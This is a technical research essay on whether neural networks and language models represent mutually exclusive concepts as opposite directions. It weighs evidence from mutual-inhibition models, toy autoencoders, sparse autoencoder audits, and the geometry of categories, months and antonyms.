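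Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Let each inhibit the other with strength w, and let b₁ and b₂ be their external inputs. Their activities x₁ and x₂ change according to

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(b₁ − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(b₂ − w x₁)

While both neurons are active, the ReLUs have no effect, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (w − 1)(x₁ − x₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

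The difference settles at a fixed value if w is less than 1, but if w is greater than 1, any departure from the balance point grows exponentially until one neuron falls silent. Adding the equations shows that the sum always settles, since its coefficient is −(1 + w). This agrees with the general test in an earlier conference paper of the same title by Hahnloser and Seung, under which a set is permitted only if the matrix I − W, restricted to its members, has positive eigenvalues, where W holds the connection strengths. For the two neurons, the eigenvalues are 1 + w and 1 − w, so the pair is forbidden once w reaches 1.

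With w = 2 and an input of 1 to each neuron, the network has a joint steady state at (1/3, 1/3), but it is unstable. From (0.34, 0.33), the difference between the two activities grows by a factor of e in each unit of time, and the network ends up at (1, 0). From (0.33, 0.34), it ends up at (0, 1). With w = 0.5, both neurons stay active and settle at 2/3.

The two neurons still can't stay active together when their inputs are unequal. If w = 2, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 1.5, the network can rest at (1, 0) or at (0, 1.5), depending on where it starts, so the neuron with the weaker input can silence the other if it starts sufficiently more active. Hahnloser and Seung prove that a network whose activity always settles has forbidden sets if and only if some input gives it more than one stable state.

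This mechanism handles larger sets much better than a simplex does. Any set that contains a forbidden set is also forbidden. If ten neurons all inhibit one another with a strength above 1, every pair is forbidden, so all 1,013 combinations of two or more neurons are too. A simplex of ten feature directions merges only one of these combinations with an allowed state. But by the same theorem, every subset of a permitted set is permitted, so although the weights can prevent a and b from being active together, they can't encode the implication that b is active whenever a is.

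A simple rule can also produce such weights from data. *Pattern completion in symmetric threshold-linear networks* (Curto and Morrison, 2016) describes one that starts every connection with inhibition slightly above 1 and lowers it to slightly below 1 once the two neurons have been active together in a training pattern. The final weights record which pairs have been active together and which have not.

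Curto and Morrison tested the rule on a simulated code for an animal's position in a square box. Each of 200 neurons responded to one region of the box, and about 14 were active at any position. The researchers corrupted these patterns and let the network settle. Across 100 levels of noise, some of which added about 19 false activations or deleted half of the true ones, the average error in the recovered position never exceeded about a fifth of the box's side length.

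### What a one-pass code lacks

A recurrent network of this kind differs from an antipodal pair in several ways that matter for whether exclusivity is encoded.

First, the inhibition saves no space. The two neurons' activities span two dimensions, so they can represent (1, 1), and a researcher can set them to that state. The inhibition then drives the network away from it. Exclusivity here comes from the connections rather than from a shortage of dimensions, whereas in an antipodal pair it is hard to tell exclusivity apart from such a shortage.

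The antipodal code and the recurrent network also handle conflicting input differently. An antipodal pair with both features fully on reads as "neither", whereas the recurrent network with w = 2 and equal inputs moves to (1, 0) or (0, 1) after the slightest disturbance. For heads and tails on a single coin, either of these states is at least possible. A one-pass code computes its readouts once, so it has no later step to resolve a conflict, and it can't complete or correct a pattern as Curto and Morrison's network does.

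The two cases share some mathematics. In the two-neuron network, the sum of the neurons' activities settles while the difference determines the winner, so the decision runs along a single signed axis. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* shows that neural models of such choices can be reduced to a one-dimensional equation. A signed axis may therefore be a fair summary of a network that enforces exclusion, but a signed axis in a one-pass network doesn't necessarily enforce it.

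### What the view predicts

If opposing directions encode exclusivity, a network should still represent mutually exclusive features in opposing directions when it has enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

The closest published test is evidence against the claim that the geometry encodes exclusivity. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve features with a cyclic pattern of correlations and varied the number of hidden dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the models formed antipodal pairs. With twelve, the weights approached the identity matrix, which puts all the features at right angles to each other. However, a cyclic pattern of correlations doesn't make any two features mutually exclusive. If opposed features sometimes occur together, a network with enough dimensions can reduce its reconstruction error by separating them.

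The toy autoencoder's loss does not determine whether strictly exclusive features get opposite directions. If two such features are represented in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 and biases of 0, the loss is exactly zero at every angle from 90° to 180° between them, because the ReLU removes negative interference. Within that range, the loss does not push the directions apart or together, so the final angle would depend on where they started. Opposition at 180° would then be evidence of some pressure beyond the toy model's loss.

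Noise could supply that pressure. Suppose that each readout contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, perhaps from other features, and that the first feature is fully on. At 90°, the second feature's readout before the ReLU is only noise, so it is positive half the time, and the average squared error after the ReLU is 0.005. At 180°, the readout before the ReLU is −1 plus noise, so the noise would have to exceed ten standard deviations to produce a false positive. This extra margin has no drawback for features that never occur together. It seems to be the best reason to expect opposition in networks with plenty of space, but none of the experiments above isolates the effect of noise.

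The view also predicts that later layers use the cancellation. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, explain why this is hard to establish. They trained a small network to compute "exactly one of these two is on" for six pairs of features. Even with enough hidden neurons to keep the features separate, the network used inhibition when both members of a pair were on. A hidden signal for "at least one" excited the output, and a signal for "both" cancelled it. When they narrowed the hidden layer, inhibition also appeared between unrelated features. Only the first kind of inhibition performs a function the task requires, and in a large trained network nobody knows in advance which kind a given negative weight reflects.

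Hamblin and colleagues also examined a neuron in an image classifier that responds to curves at a particular orientation. The images that inhibited it most contained curves at the opposing orientation, which looks like a meaningful opposition that a later layer uses. But such oppositions may be unusual outside the early layers. People could learn to predict the most inhibiting images from the most exciting ones in the first layer, but not in later layers, where the pairings looked arbitrary.

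The evidence that a network uses opposing directions is clearer when a signed axis stands for a single quantity. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, for example north-west. A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from the network's embeddings, with an R² of 0.98 on cities that the probe hadn't seen. When the researchers removed everything except the coordinate directions, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed just those directions, it fell to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. "Further north" and "further south" exclude each other, and the task is solved by subtracting one city's latitude from the other's. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so co-occurrence can't explain the geometry. But the network needed latitude as a number, so describing a latitude axis as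 two separate features that the network has learned to treat as exclusive would be a stretch.

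## The case that the lost joint state is a side effect

Antipodal pairs also form between unrelated features. This suggests a simpler explanation, in which a network opposes two features to save space because it has too few dimensions, and merging "both" with "neither" is a side effect. Ivanov and colleagues call this kind of sharing "a compression trick we would like to undo".

### Independent features form pairs too

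Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with 30 dimensions on 400 independent features of equal importance and sparsity. They measured the number of dimensions per represented feature by dividing 30 by the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. This sum roughly counts the represented features, because a represented feature has a squared length of about 1 and an ignored one about 0. The ratio stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. In that range, the directions formed antipodal pairs, so the models stored about 60 features in 30 dimensions, although no two features excluded each other in the data.

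The nearly perfect pairs in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also came from independent features. Each feature was on in 5% of inputs, so both features in a pair were on in about one input out of 400.

In a smaller experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent two independent features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, along with the sparsity of both. Depending on these settings, the models left out the second feature, used the whole dimension for it, or stored it in the opposite direction to the first, with abrupt changes between the three outcomes. The models stored the features in opposite directions only when the features were sparse.

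Shi and colleagues work out why for two equally important on-or-off features, each on with probability p. A code that drops one feature makes an error of 1 whenever that feature is on, for an average error of p. The antipodal code makes an error of 1 on each feature when both are on, for an average of 2p². It is therefore better whenever

2p² < p, or p < 1/2

For p = 0.1, opposing the features gives an error of 0.02, and dropping the second gives 0.1. If the second feature has a lower importance I, dropping it gives an error of Ip and opposing it gives (1 + I)p², so the value of p below which opposing gives less error falls to I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it has to be on in less than about 9% of inputs.

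Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder can reduce its error on the dropped feature by predicting the feature's average instead of zero. This lowers the error of dropping it to p(1 − p), and the threshold to 1/3. If the antipodal code also uses its best bias, the threshold is about 0.38. Rare features have probabilities far below all of these thresholds, so in a crowded layer, opposing two of them gives lower error than dropping one, whether or not they exclude each other.

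### How much an antipodal pair reveals

Bayes' rule shows how much one can infer from seeing two features in opposite directions:

odds of exclusivity after = odds before × P(opposed | exclusive) / P(opposed | not exclusive)

Suppose a layer stores 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs. Six of the features form three mutually exclusive pairs, and training always puts these partners opposite each other. There are 1,770 possible pairs, so the odds that a randomly chosen pair is exclusive are 3 to 1,767. The first probability in the ratio is 1. The second is 27/1,767, because the other 54 features also have to pair up. The odds after seeing the opposition are

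3/1,767 × 1,767/27 = 1/9

which is a probability of 10%. Opposition has raised the probability from 0.17% to 10%, so it helps to find candidates, but nine out of ten opposed pairs are still not exclusive.

Actual training is less reliable than this. In the small autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, opposition was only about nine times as common with the strongest gate as without it. If the strongest gate represents exclusivity, observing opposition would raise the probability that a pair is exclusive from 1% to about 8%.

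Training the network repeatedly can provide better evidence, since the same two features are unlikely to point in opposite directions by chance in many runs. But some regularity in the data other than exclusivity could cause the opposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a revised version of the comparison of class directions described earlier, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that features that always activated together were also arranged predictably, at right angles.

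Huang and Hahn would interpret the pairs of independent features differently. They suggest that mutual exclusivity is a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity, and that sparsity encourages mutual exclusivity. If two independent features are each on in 5% of inputs, then when at least one is on, only one is on about 97% of the time. Perhaps the network gives them opposing directions because they are nearly exclusive in the data.

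This account seems right about the mechanism, but it makes opposition much less informative. If rarity alone makes two features exclusive enough to be given opposite directions, then marine biology and abstract algebra can end up opposite each other for the same reason as heads and tails.

A better reply is that unrelated features form so many pairs only in small, crowded layers. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same autoencoder with 10,000 independent features. They distinguish small models, where directions settle into pairs and polytopes, from large ones, where they treat the overlaps as nearly random. In the large models, the average squared cosine is about 1/m when the features far outnumber the m dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical cosine would then be about 0.03 in size, and two unrelated features would almost never reach −0.9. An opposed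 pair in such a layer therefore needs an explanation other than chance, but exclusivity is only one candidate.

### A state that never occurs has no effect on the loss

Destroying a joint state never lowers the training loss by itself. The loss averages over the inputs that occur, so each joint state counts in proportion to its frequency. If two features never occur together, their joint state has zero weight, and the loss is the same whether or not the network preserves it. If they occasionally occur together, destroying their joint state increases the loss.

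Guo and colleagues give the exact trade-off for a layer whose dimensions are all taken, when one more feature is added opposite an existing one. For feature values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, their formula becomes

change in squared error = −(p/3 − p²/4) + q/3

where p is how often the new feature is on and q is how often both are on. The part in brackets is the benefit of representing the feature instead of guessing its average. The lost joint state appears only in q/3, which is either a cost or zero.

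For p = 0.1, the benefit is 0.0308 before accounting for collisions. If the two features are independent, q is 0.01 and collisions reduce the benefit by 0.0033, to 0.0275. If the features are mutually exclusive, the benefit stays at 0.0308. Independent features therefore provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit that mutually exclusive features do.

The formula also doesn't depend on whether q is above or below the chance level. Two features that are each on in 20% of inputs and together in 1% are strongly anticorrelated, since chance would give 4%. But the formula gives their collisions exactly the same penalty as those of two independent features that are each on in 10% of inputs, and so also together in 1%.

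### Noisy evidence can reward suppression

The zero-probability argument assumes that the network only has to reproduce its input. That is true of the toy autoencoder, but a layer in a larger network may have to infer which features are present from unreliable evidence. Evidence for both features can then occur together even if the features never do.

Suppose one detector responds to heads and another to tails, and glare adds the same amount e to both. The amount varies between inputs, so a constant bias can't remove it. A coin showing heads gives (1 + e, e) and no coin gives (e, e), while the correct outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0). For e = 0.3, perpendicular directions pass the glare on to both readouts, for a squared error of 0.18 in each case. An antipodal pair keeps only the difference between the two values, h, which is 1 for heads and 0 for no coin, so it gets both cases exactly right.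 With glare, training does reward discarding the sum of the two values, and without the sum the network can't represent "both on".

Noise that affects only one detector favours an angle between perpendicular and opposite. If a coin showing heads gives (1, 0.3), perpendicular directions again output a false 0.3 for tails, for a squared error of 0.09. An antipodal pair removes the false 0.3 but also lowers the correct readout by 0.3, so the output is (0.7, 0) and the error is the same. For directions of length 1, the best angle in this example is about 106°, with an error of about 0.007. Suppression can therefore reduce the error from noisy evidence, but complete opposition is favoured only when the two features share much of the noise.

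This reply is good in principle, but the experiments so far support only part of it. Prieto and colleagues found that in their networks trained on the words of Wikipedia passages, words that often accompany "Beatles" raise its readout. When those words occur without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive. So the networks learned to suppress misleading evidence, but they did it using a bias rather than an opposing feature.

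### The pairs separate when there is enough space

Prieto and colleagues ran the closest published test of the encoding view when they varied the width of their autoencoders. Their data had twelve on-or-off features arranged in a circle like the months of the year. To generate each input, they picked a point on the circle and turned on each feature with a probability that was higher for features closer to that point. With the settings they list as defaults, each feature is on in about 36% of inputs. Two opposite features are both on in about 0.5% of inputs, compared with the 13% expected if they were independent.

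| Dimensions | Arrangement learned with a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle that follows the correlations |
| 6 to 10 | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | All features at right angles |

The features were as strongly anticorrelated when the layer had twelve dimensions as when it had six, but they no longer pointed in opposite directions. Anticorrelation therefore helped determine the arrangement only when the network was short of dimensions. In the narrowest layers, even features that often occurred together had to overlap, so opposite directions were only one part of a circular arrangement.

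*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a similar result for 20 independent features in 20 dimensions. Every feature eventually got its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity, up to 99%. At the highest sparsity, about 82% of the features still seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Such rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions rarely receive useful updates. Shared dimensions in a wide layer may therefore be left over from incomplete training.

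A wide layer may also have less usable space than its size suggests. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 384-dimensional activations on ten classes, using different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. 95% of the variance in the activations was in 29 dimensions at the lowest strength and six at the highest. Features in a layer with hundreds of dimensions could therefore still have opposing directions because space is short.

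As noted earlier, none of this directly tests strictly exclusive features, which the network has no such reason to separate.

Another reply is based on the choice of loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between the scores of the possible answers. Suppose two answers have directions of length 1 with cosine c. When the first is present at full strength, its score exceeds the second's by 1 − c, which is 1 at 90° and 2 at 180°. With weights of the same size, opposite directions therefore give a larger gap than perpendicular ones, no matter how many dimensions are available.

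However, when Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers with this loss and as many dimensions as classes, the class directions ended up at right angles. Each input had only one correct label, although it could contain evidence for several classes. Exclusive labels were evidently not enough to keep the class directions opposed in that experiment.

### Correlation can make overlap useful

Packing is only one reason for directions to overlap. Suppose two features always have the same value t, and a one-dimensional layer gives both the same direction, with a squared length of 1/2. Each readout is then

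t/2 + t/2 = t

Half of the result comes from the feature itself and half from interference, and the total is exactly right. Prieto and colleagues call this kind of interference constructive.

They show that this also works for larger sets of features. If the data vary along at most m independent directions, a linear autoencoder with m dimensions can reconstruct every feature perfectly, and the interference on each feature is a fixed fraction of that feature's value. Real data only approximately meet this condition, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to remove.

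Weight decay favours projecting the data onto m shared directions, because the squared lengths then add up to only m. Storing d features separately and filtering out the interference requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the total is about d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 for the projection and about 10,000 for separate storage.

As expected, words with related meanings formed clusters in the networks trained on Wikipedia when the width was 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened as the width increased to 800, but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages containing the word, interference from other words improved its reconstruction 81% of the time.

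Words that the network reconstructed poorly (R² below 0.3) still formed meaningful clusters. So a feature's direction can reflect the words it usually occurs with, even if the network barely represents the feature itself. Both packing and correlation can make directions overlap, so the angle between two features doesn't show what caused it.

But constructive interference also provides an argument for the other side. Suppose a coin is always present, so exactly one of heads and tails is on. Let the two directions be opposite, each with a squared length of 1/2, and give both readouts a bias of 1/2:

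readout of heads = x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1/2

This gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, even without the ReLU. The squared lengths add up to 1, the smallest total that gives the correct outputs, while perpendicular directions would need 2. Weight decay should therefore produce an antipodal pair even in a layer with plenty of space, because exactly one of the two features is always on.

This stops working if inputs with neither feature are common, because the positive bias would make both readouts 1/2 on each of them. Exact reconstruction then requires both biases to be zero or negative, so each direction needs a length of at least 1, and the weight decay penalty is the same at every angle from 90° to 180°. The argument from evidence had the same limitation.

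### An experiment to separate the two views

None of the experiments above varies exclusivity, width and noise independently. An experiment with a toy autoencoder could do this with fairly little compute. Each feature would be on in 10% of inputs, and selected pairs would occur together in 1% of inputs, in 0.1%, or never. Keeping each feature's frequency at 10% would avoid confusing rarity with exclusivity, a problem with the gate that Samanta and colleagues used.

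The network's width would range from half the number of features to twice that number. The inputs would contain no noise, separate noise for each feature, or noise shared by both members of a pair, and the network would always have to output the noise-free values. Each combination of width and noise would need many random starts, enough training for the angles to stop changing, and runs with and without weight decay.

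The most informative case is a wide layer with clean inputs and no weight decay. Random directions in a wide layer start nearly perpendicular, and the loss barely pushes a strictly exclusive pair further apart. If exclusive pairs still ended up near 180° in most runs, while independent pairs stayed near 90°, this would be strong evidence that exclusivity itself shapes the geometry. If opposition appeared only in narrow layers, saving space would be the better explanation. The calculations above suggest a mixed result, in which exclusive pairs in wide layers become opposed under shared noise but not with clean inputs.

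After training, researchers should turn on both features of each pair and check whether the network's own readouts show both, and whether a newly trained decoder can recover both values from the activation. If only the new decoder succeeds, the network has suppressed the joint state, but the activation still contains it.

Researchers could then continue training on data in which the exclusive features occur together in 1% of inputs, as independent features would. In a wide layer, the two features should stop pointing in opposite directions, because each co-occurrence now adds to the loss and the layer has room to represent them separately. A narrow layer might switch to different pairs but would still have to oppose some of its features.

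## Whether opposite directions in language models mark exclusive concepts

Researchers don't choose the features of a trained language model, so they can't make two features mutually exclusive and see how that affects their directions. They can instead find opposite directions and check whether the concepts they represent exclude each other, or take mutually exclusive concepts and measure the angle between their directions.

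### What lies on the two sides of an axis

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports a blinded test of the first kind. Its SAE has signed latents, so one latent can respond to one concept when positive and to another when negative. The researchers trained it on activations from three sites in the middle of two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B: the output of the attention step, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and the residual stream, which is the running sum of the layers' outputs.

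They sampled 25 latents that were active in both directions from each of these six combinations, 150 in all. They represented each side of a latent by 12 short passages with the activating token highlighted, eight from among that side's strongest activations and four chosen at random. Two language models judged the latents without seeing labels or activation strengths. Each described the two sides and then classified their relation as coherent opposition, same domain without opposition, unrelated, or indeterminate.

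The judges agreed on coherent opposition for 2 of 135 latents (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%). They found none among randomly paired sides of different latents. Their most common verdict was "unrelated", which they gave at nearly the same rate whatever they were comparing.

| Items compared | Number sampled | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware latent | 150 | 64% |
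| Sides of two different latents, paired at random | 30 | 65% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite latents of an ordinary gated SAE | 30 | 63% |

Both judges correctly labelled all four clear opposites among the calibration items, so they could recognise obvious opposition. They were less reliable on harder material: when the researchers split the passages from a single side into two halves, the judges found the halves related in only 75% of cases. Their overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they missed opposition as often as they missed this relatedness, the true rate of opposition would still be only about 2%.

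A bigger problem is that both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides of only 36% of the latents, so some of the "unrelated" verdicts may concern latents with no clear meaning. One of the few real exceptions had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other.

The last row of the table bears most directly on the geometry. A signed latent puts both of its sides on one line, even if the language model's own directions aren't opposite. For two exclusive features with cosine c, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that sharing the best single line loses an average share of

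(1 + c)/2

of their squared length. This is zero for exact opposites, 5% for a cosine of −0.9 and half for perpendicular features. An SAE that is short of latents may accept some of that loss. The ordinary SAE, by contrast, learned its two directions separately, and they still came out nearly opposite. However, 30 pairs is a small sample. If 5% of such pairs were meaningful opposites, a sample of 30 would contain none about a fifth of the time.

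The audit also tested for opposite meanings, which isn't quite the same as testing for exclusivity, because two unrelated concepts might never be active on the same token. The paper suggests that training pairs whichever features are most anticorrelated, and that these pairs only occasionally have opposite meanings.

One latent in Pythia-1B's attention output responds on its positive side to passages about education-reform groups such as Parent Revolution, and on its negative side to corporate marketing text and media owned by Rupert Murdoch. One negative-side example is about Murdoch's ownership of Wireless Generation, an education technology company. A single article could discuss both subjects, so they aren't exclusive, although the same token would rarely belong to both. The researchers picked this latent by hand, only as an illustration.

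### Why two-sided latents are so common

Latents in the sign-aware SAEs were often usable in both directions, but the two directions rarely formed a meaningful opposition. The share usable in both directions ranged from 3.9% in the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B to 76.7% at the same model's MLP output. A latent counted as usable in both directions if each sign was active on at least 32 tokens of held-out text, with enough total activation to estimate its scale.

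The 76.7% rate measures how an SAE uses its capacity, not the share of features with an opposite. It is weak evidence about which concepts the language model treats as opposites. On the same residual stream, the sign-aware SAE reached 3.9% and AbsTopK reached 100%. The language model and its activations were the same, so the difference must come from the SAEs. The sign-aware SAE has a dead zone around zero that a latent must leave before it counts as active, while AbsTopK has no dead zone and keeps the largest values of either sign.

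The strongest latents show a different pattern from the dictionary as a whole. Two-sided use was most common at the SmolLM3-3B MLP output, but at most one of the 64 strongest latents there had peaks of similar size on both sides. At Pythia-1B's attention output, 12 of the 64 did.

An opposite pair of latents in an ordinary SAE can also represent the two halves of one signed quantity, like the sentiment axis mentioned earlier. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves for the best non-negative SAE when the data contain a single signed variable. The best SAE gives the variable one latent if it is zero on more than half of the inputs, and two latents pointing in opposite directions if it is usually nonzero. In trained SAEs, such pairs among frequently active latents disappear when the latents can be negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) scores latents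 by whether another latent has nearly opposite weights for both reading and writing, and this score can be used to find these pairs.

### Exclusive categories and simplices

Taxonomies are a good source of exclusive concepts, since no animal is both a bird and a fish. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) estimated vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The paper used unembeddings, the vectors that a model multiplies with its final activation to score each possible next token. Categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish formed simplices, the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra.

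Park and colleagues prove that if suitable changes to the representation can produce every probability distribution over k categories, the categories' k vectors form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions. A simplex here is any set of k points that don't fit into a flat space with fewer than k − 1 dimensions. Unlike the toy autoencoder's simplex, it needn't be regular or centred on zero, and its vectors needn't form obtuse angles. For example, (3, 1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1) are the corners of a triangle, but any two of them have a cosine of 0.9.

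Simplices also form very easily in a space with thousands of dimensions, where four random points are practically certain to be the corners of a tetrahedron. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random, nonsensical categories form simplices too. The simplex result is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents categories as exclusive.

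Only one token can come next in a text, so any two different tokens exclude each other, whether they are "bird" and "fish" or "bird" and "Tuesday". Because this exclusivity is the same for every pair, it can't explain why some pairs of unembeddings are closer together than others.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They estimated a direction for each of the 28 language pairs by averaging the differences between the unembeddings of translated words. The languages within each family also formed a simplex-like shape, with more closely related languages nearer to each other. Most directions for pairs without a shared language were close to perpendicular. But the comparison shows only the absolute value of each inner product, so opposite directions would look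 the same as aligned ones. Marinov and colleagues also warn that their rescaling of the space can produce near-perpendicular directions by itself.

### How the choice of origin creates opposition

The angle between two vectors depends on the origin, and many analyses move the origin by subtracting the average of the data. In the triangle above, the average is (3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and two vectors with the last three entries reordered, and the cosine between any two of them falls from 0.9 to −0.5.

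For a single pair the effect is as large as it can be. Subtracting the average of u and v gives

(u − v)/2 and −(u − v)/2

which are exact opposites for any two different vectors. In a set of n vectors that have equal length after centring, the average cosine is always −1/(n − 1), the same as in a regular simplex. A finding that the centred vectors of a category point away from each other on average may therefore be pure arithmetic.

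The choice of inner product can have a similar effect. Park et al. and Marinov et al. use one that divides out the covariance of the unembeddings, so directions along which the unembeddings vary a lot count for less. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6. If the unembeddings have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the rescaled vectors are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and their cosine is −0.6 even though the network is the same.

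Centring may still be appropriate. Prieto and colleagues point out that a linear autoencoder with the best bias works with each feature's deviation from its average. If later layers of a language model do the same, the centred angle may be the relevant one, but calculating that angle can't establish how those layers read the activation.

### How co-occurrence shapes the angles

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation of the category geometry that doesn't mention exclusivity. They begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. The inner product of two word vectors approximates

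M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / [½ (P₁₂ + P₁P₂)]

where P₁₂ is how often the two words occur near each other, and P₁ and P₂ are their individual frequencies. M is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, positive for words that do so more often, and −2 for words that never do.

Unlike the toy autoencoder, the formula favours a negative inner product between words that do not co-occur, which supports the encoding view. But Nava and Wyart found that words close together in WordNet co-occur more often than distant ones, even when they name exclusive categories. For a small taxonomy of organisms, their fitted curve is M = 1.967 e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, via "animal", while "bird" and "tree" are four steps apart. The curve gives these exclusive pairs cosines of about 0.08 and 0.007, so neither pair has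 opposite directions.

Opposition appears when the vectors are split into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. One component has opposite signs for plants and animals, and a later one can have opposite signs for "bird" and "fish", even though their full vectors are almost perpendicular. Centring the vectors by subtracting the average of "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" has a milder effect. The fitted curve then gives a cosine of −0.26 for "bird" and "fish", and −0.37 for "bird" and "tree".

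Nava and Wyart found the same pattern of components in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, so word statistics may also account for much of the category geometry in language models. They probably don't account for all of it, since *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 language models and found that co-occurrence alone could not explain the similarity of their concept geometry.

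### Months of the year

A date falls in only one month, but texts often mention several months. In the Wikipedia passages that Prieto and colleagues used, "January" occurred more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". Their autoencoder arranged the twelve month words in a circle in calendar order.

If the months are evenly spaced on the circle, January is directly opposite July, at an obtuse angle to May, June, August and September, at right angles to April and October, and at an acute angle to the other four. But January excludes all eleven other months equally. The angles therefore represent how far apart two months are in the year, and taking opposition as a sign of exclusivity would wrongly imply that January and February are compatible. In wider autoencoders, the directions for the month words moved closer to right angles with each other, as the side-effect view predicts.

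Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, came close to testing what happens if the words become exclusive in the data. They proved that the vectors for the months form a circle if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. Then they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. If only the months' co-occurrence with each other mattered, M would now be close to −2 for every pair, and the twelve vectors should form a regular simplex. Instead, the circle survived in embeddings of moderate dimension.

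Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that also affects how the months co-occur with other words. "December" and "January" still appear near the same winter words, even if they never appear together. This is strong evidence against a simple rule that features that never co-occur get opposite directions, at least for word embeddings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the statistics of musical chords.

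### Antonyms

Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" often have a high cosine similarity rather than opposite directions, because they describe the same property and occur in similar contexts. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) calls this the antonym paradox and describes such words as differing only along one axis of polarity. If "hot" is at (3, 1) and "cold" is at (3, −1), for example, their second coordinates are opposite, but the shared temperature component gives a cosine of 0.8.

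In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared antonyms with synonyms in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity barely distinguished the two, especially after the first layer. They also trained linear classifiers to tell from a model's activations how the two words in a short prompt were related. On words the classifiers hadn't seen in training, accuracy on antonyms peaked at 68% in Pythia, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama. So Llama represents that two words are opposites when both are in the prompt, but as a relation between them, which doesn't require the words to point in opposite directions.

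There is better evidence for meaningful signed axes. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) defined axes by the difference between antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel". The positions of other words on these axes correlated strongly with human ratings. The definition doesn't guarantee this correlation, only that the two antonyms lie at different ends of their axis. But most words are neither kind nor cruel, and an axis of kindness may represent a single quantity, as with latitude, rather than two exclusive concepts.

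### Separating exclusivity from rarity

Writers often mention mutually exclusive concepts together because they are comparing them or choosing between them. "The soup was hot but the beer was cold" uses both words without contradiction because they describe different things. Compatible subjects such as marine biology and abstract algebra rarely appear in the same text. There are therefore four kinds of pair, since exclusive and compatible concepts can each appear together often or rarely.

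| | Often in the same passage | Rarely in the same passage |
|---|---|---|
| Can't both be true of one thing | Hot and cold drinks | Words in Finnish and words in Thai |
| Can both be true of one thing | Texts about Christmas and about December | Texts about marine biology and about abstract algebra |

If networks give features opposite directions because the features are mutually exclusive, both pairs in the top row should be opposed. If they do it because the features rarely occur together, both pairs in the right-hand column should be opposed. The measurements of months, antonyms and animal categories mostly belong in the top left, where the full vectors are usually not opposed. This is evidence against the view that language models generally represent exclusivity by opposition. A proponent of the encoding view can still argue that some signed axes are meaningful, and that word2vec's statistics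 favour opposition for words that never occur together.

The audit supports the side-effect view, because most opposed latents weren't recognisably opposite in meaning. But it doesn't show that a shortage of space caused the pairings, because the researchers didn't vary the width of the language models and the SAEs may have introduced some of the pairings.

No published measurement seems to compare all four kinds of pair. Most work on categories uses unembeddings. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines intermediate layers, but it measures how well a linear map recovers a concept's parent category, not the angle between two categories with the same parent.

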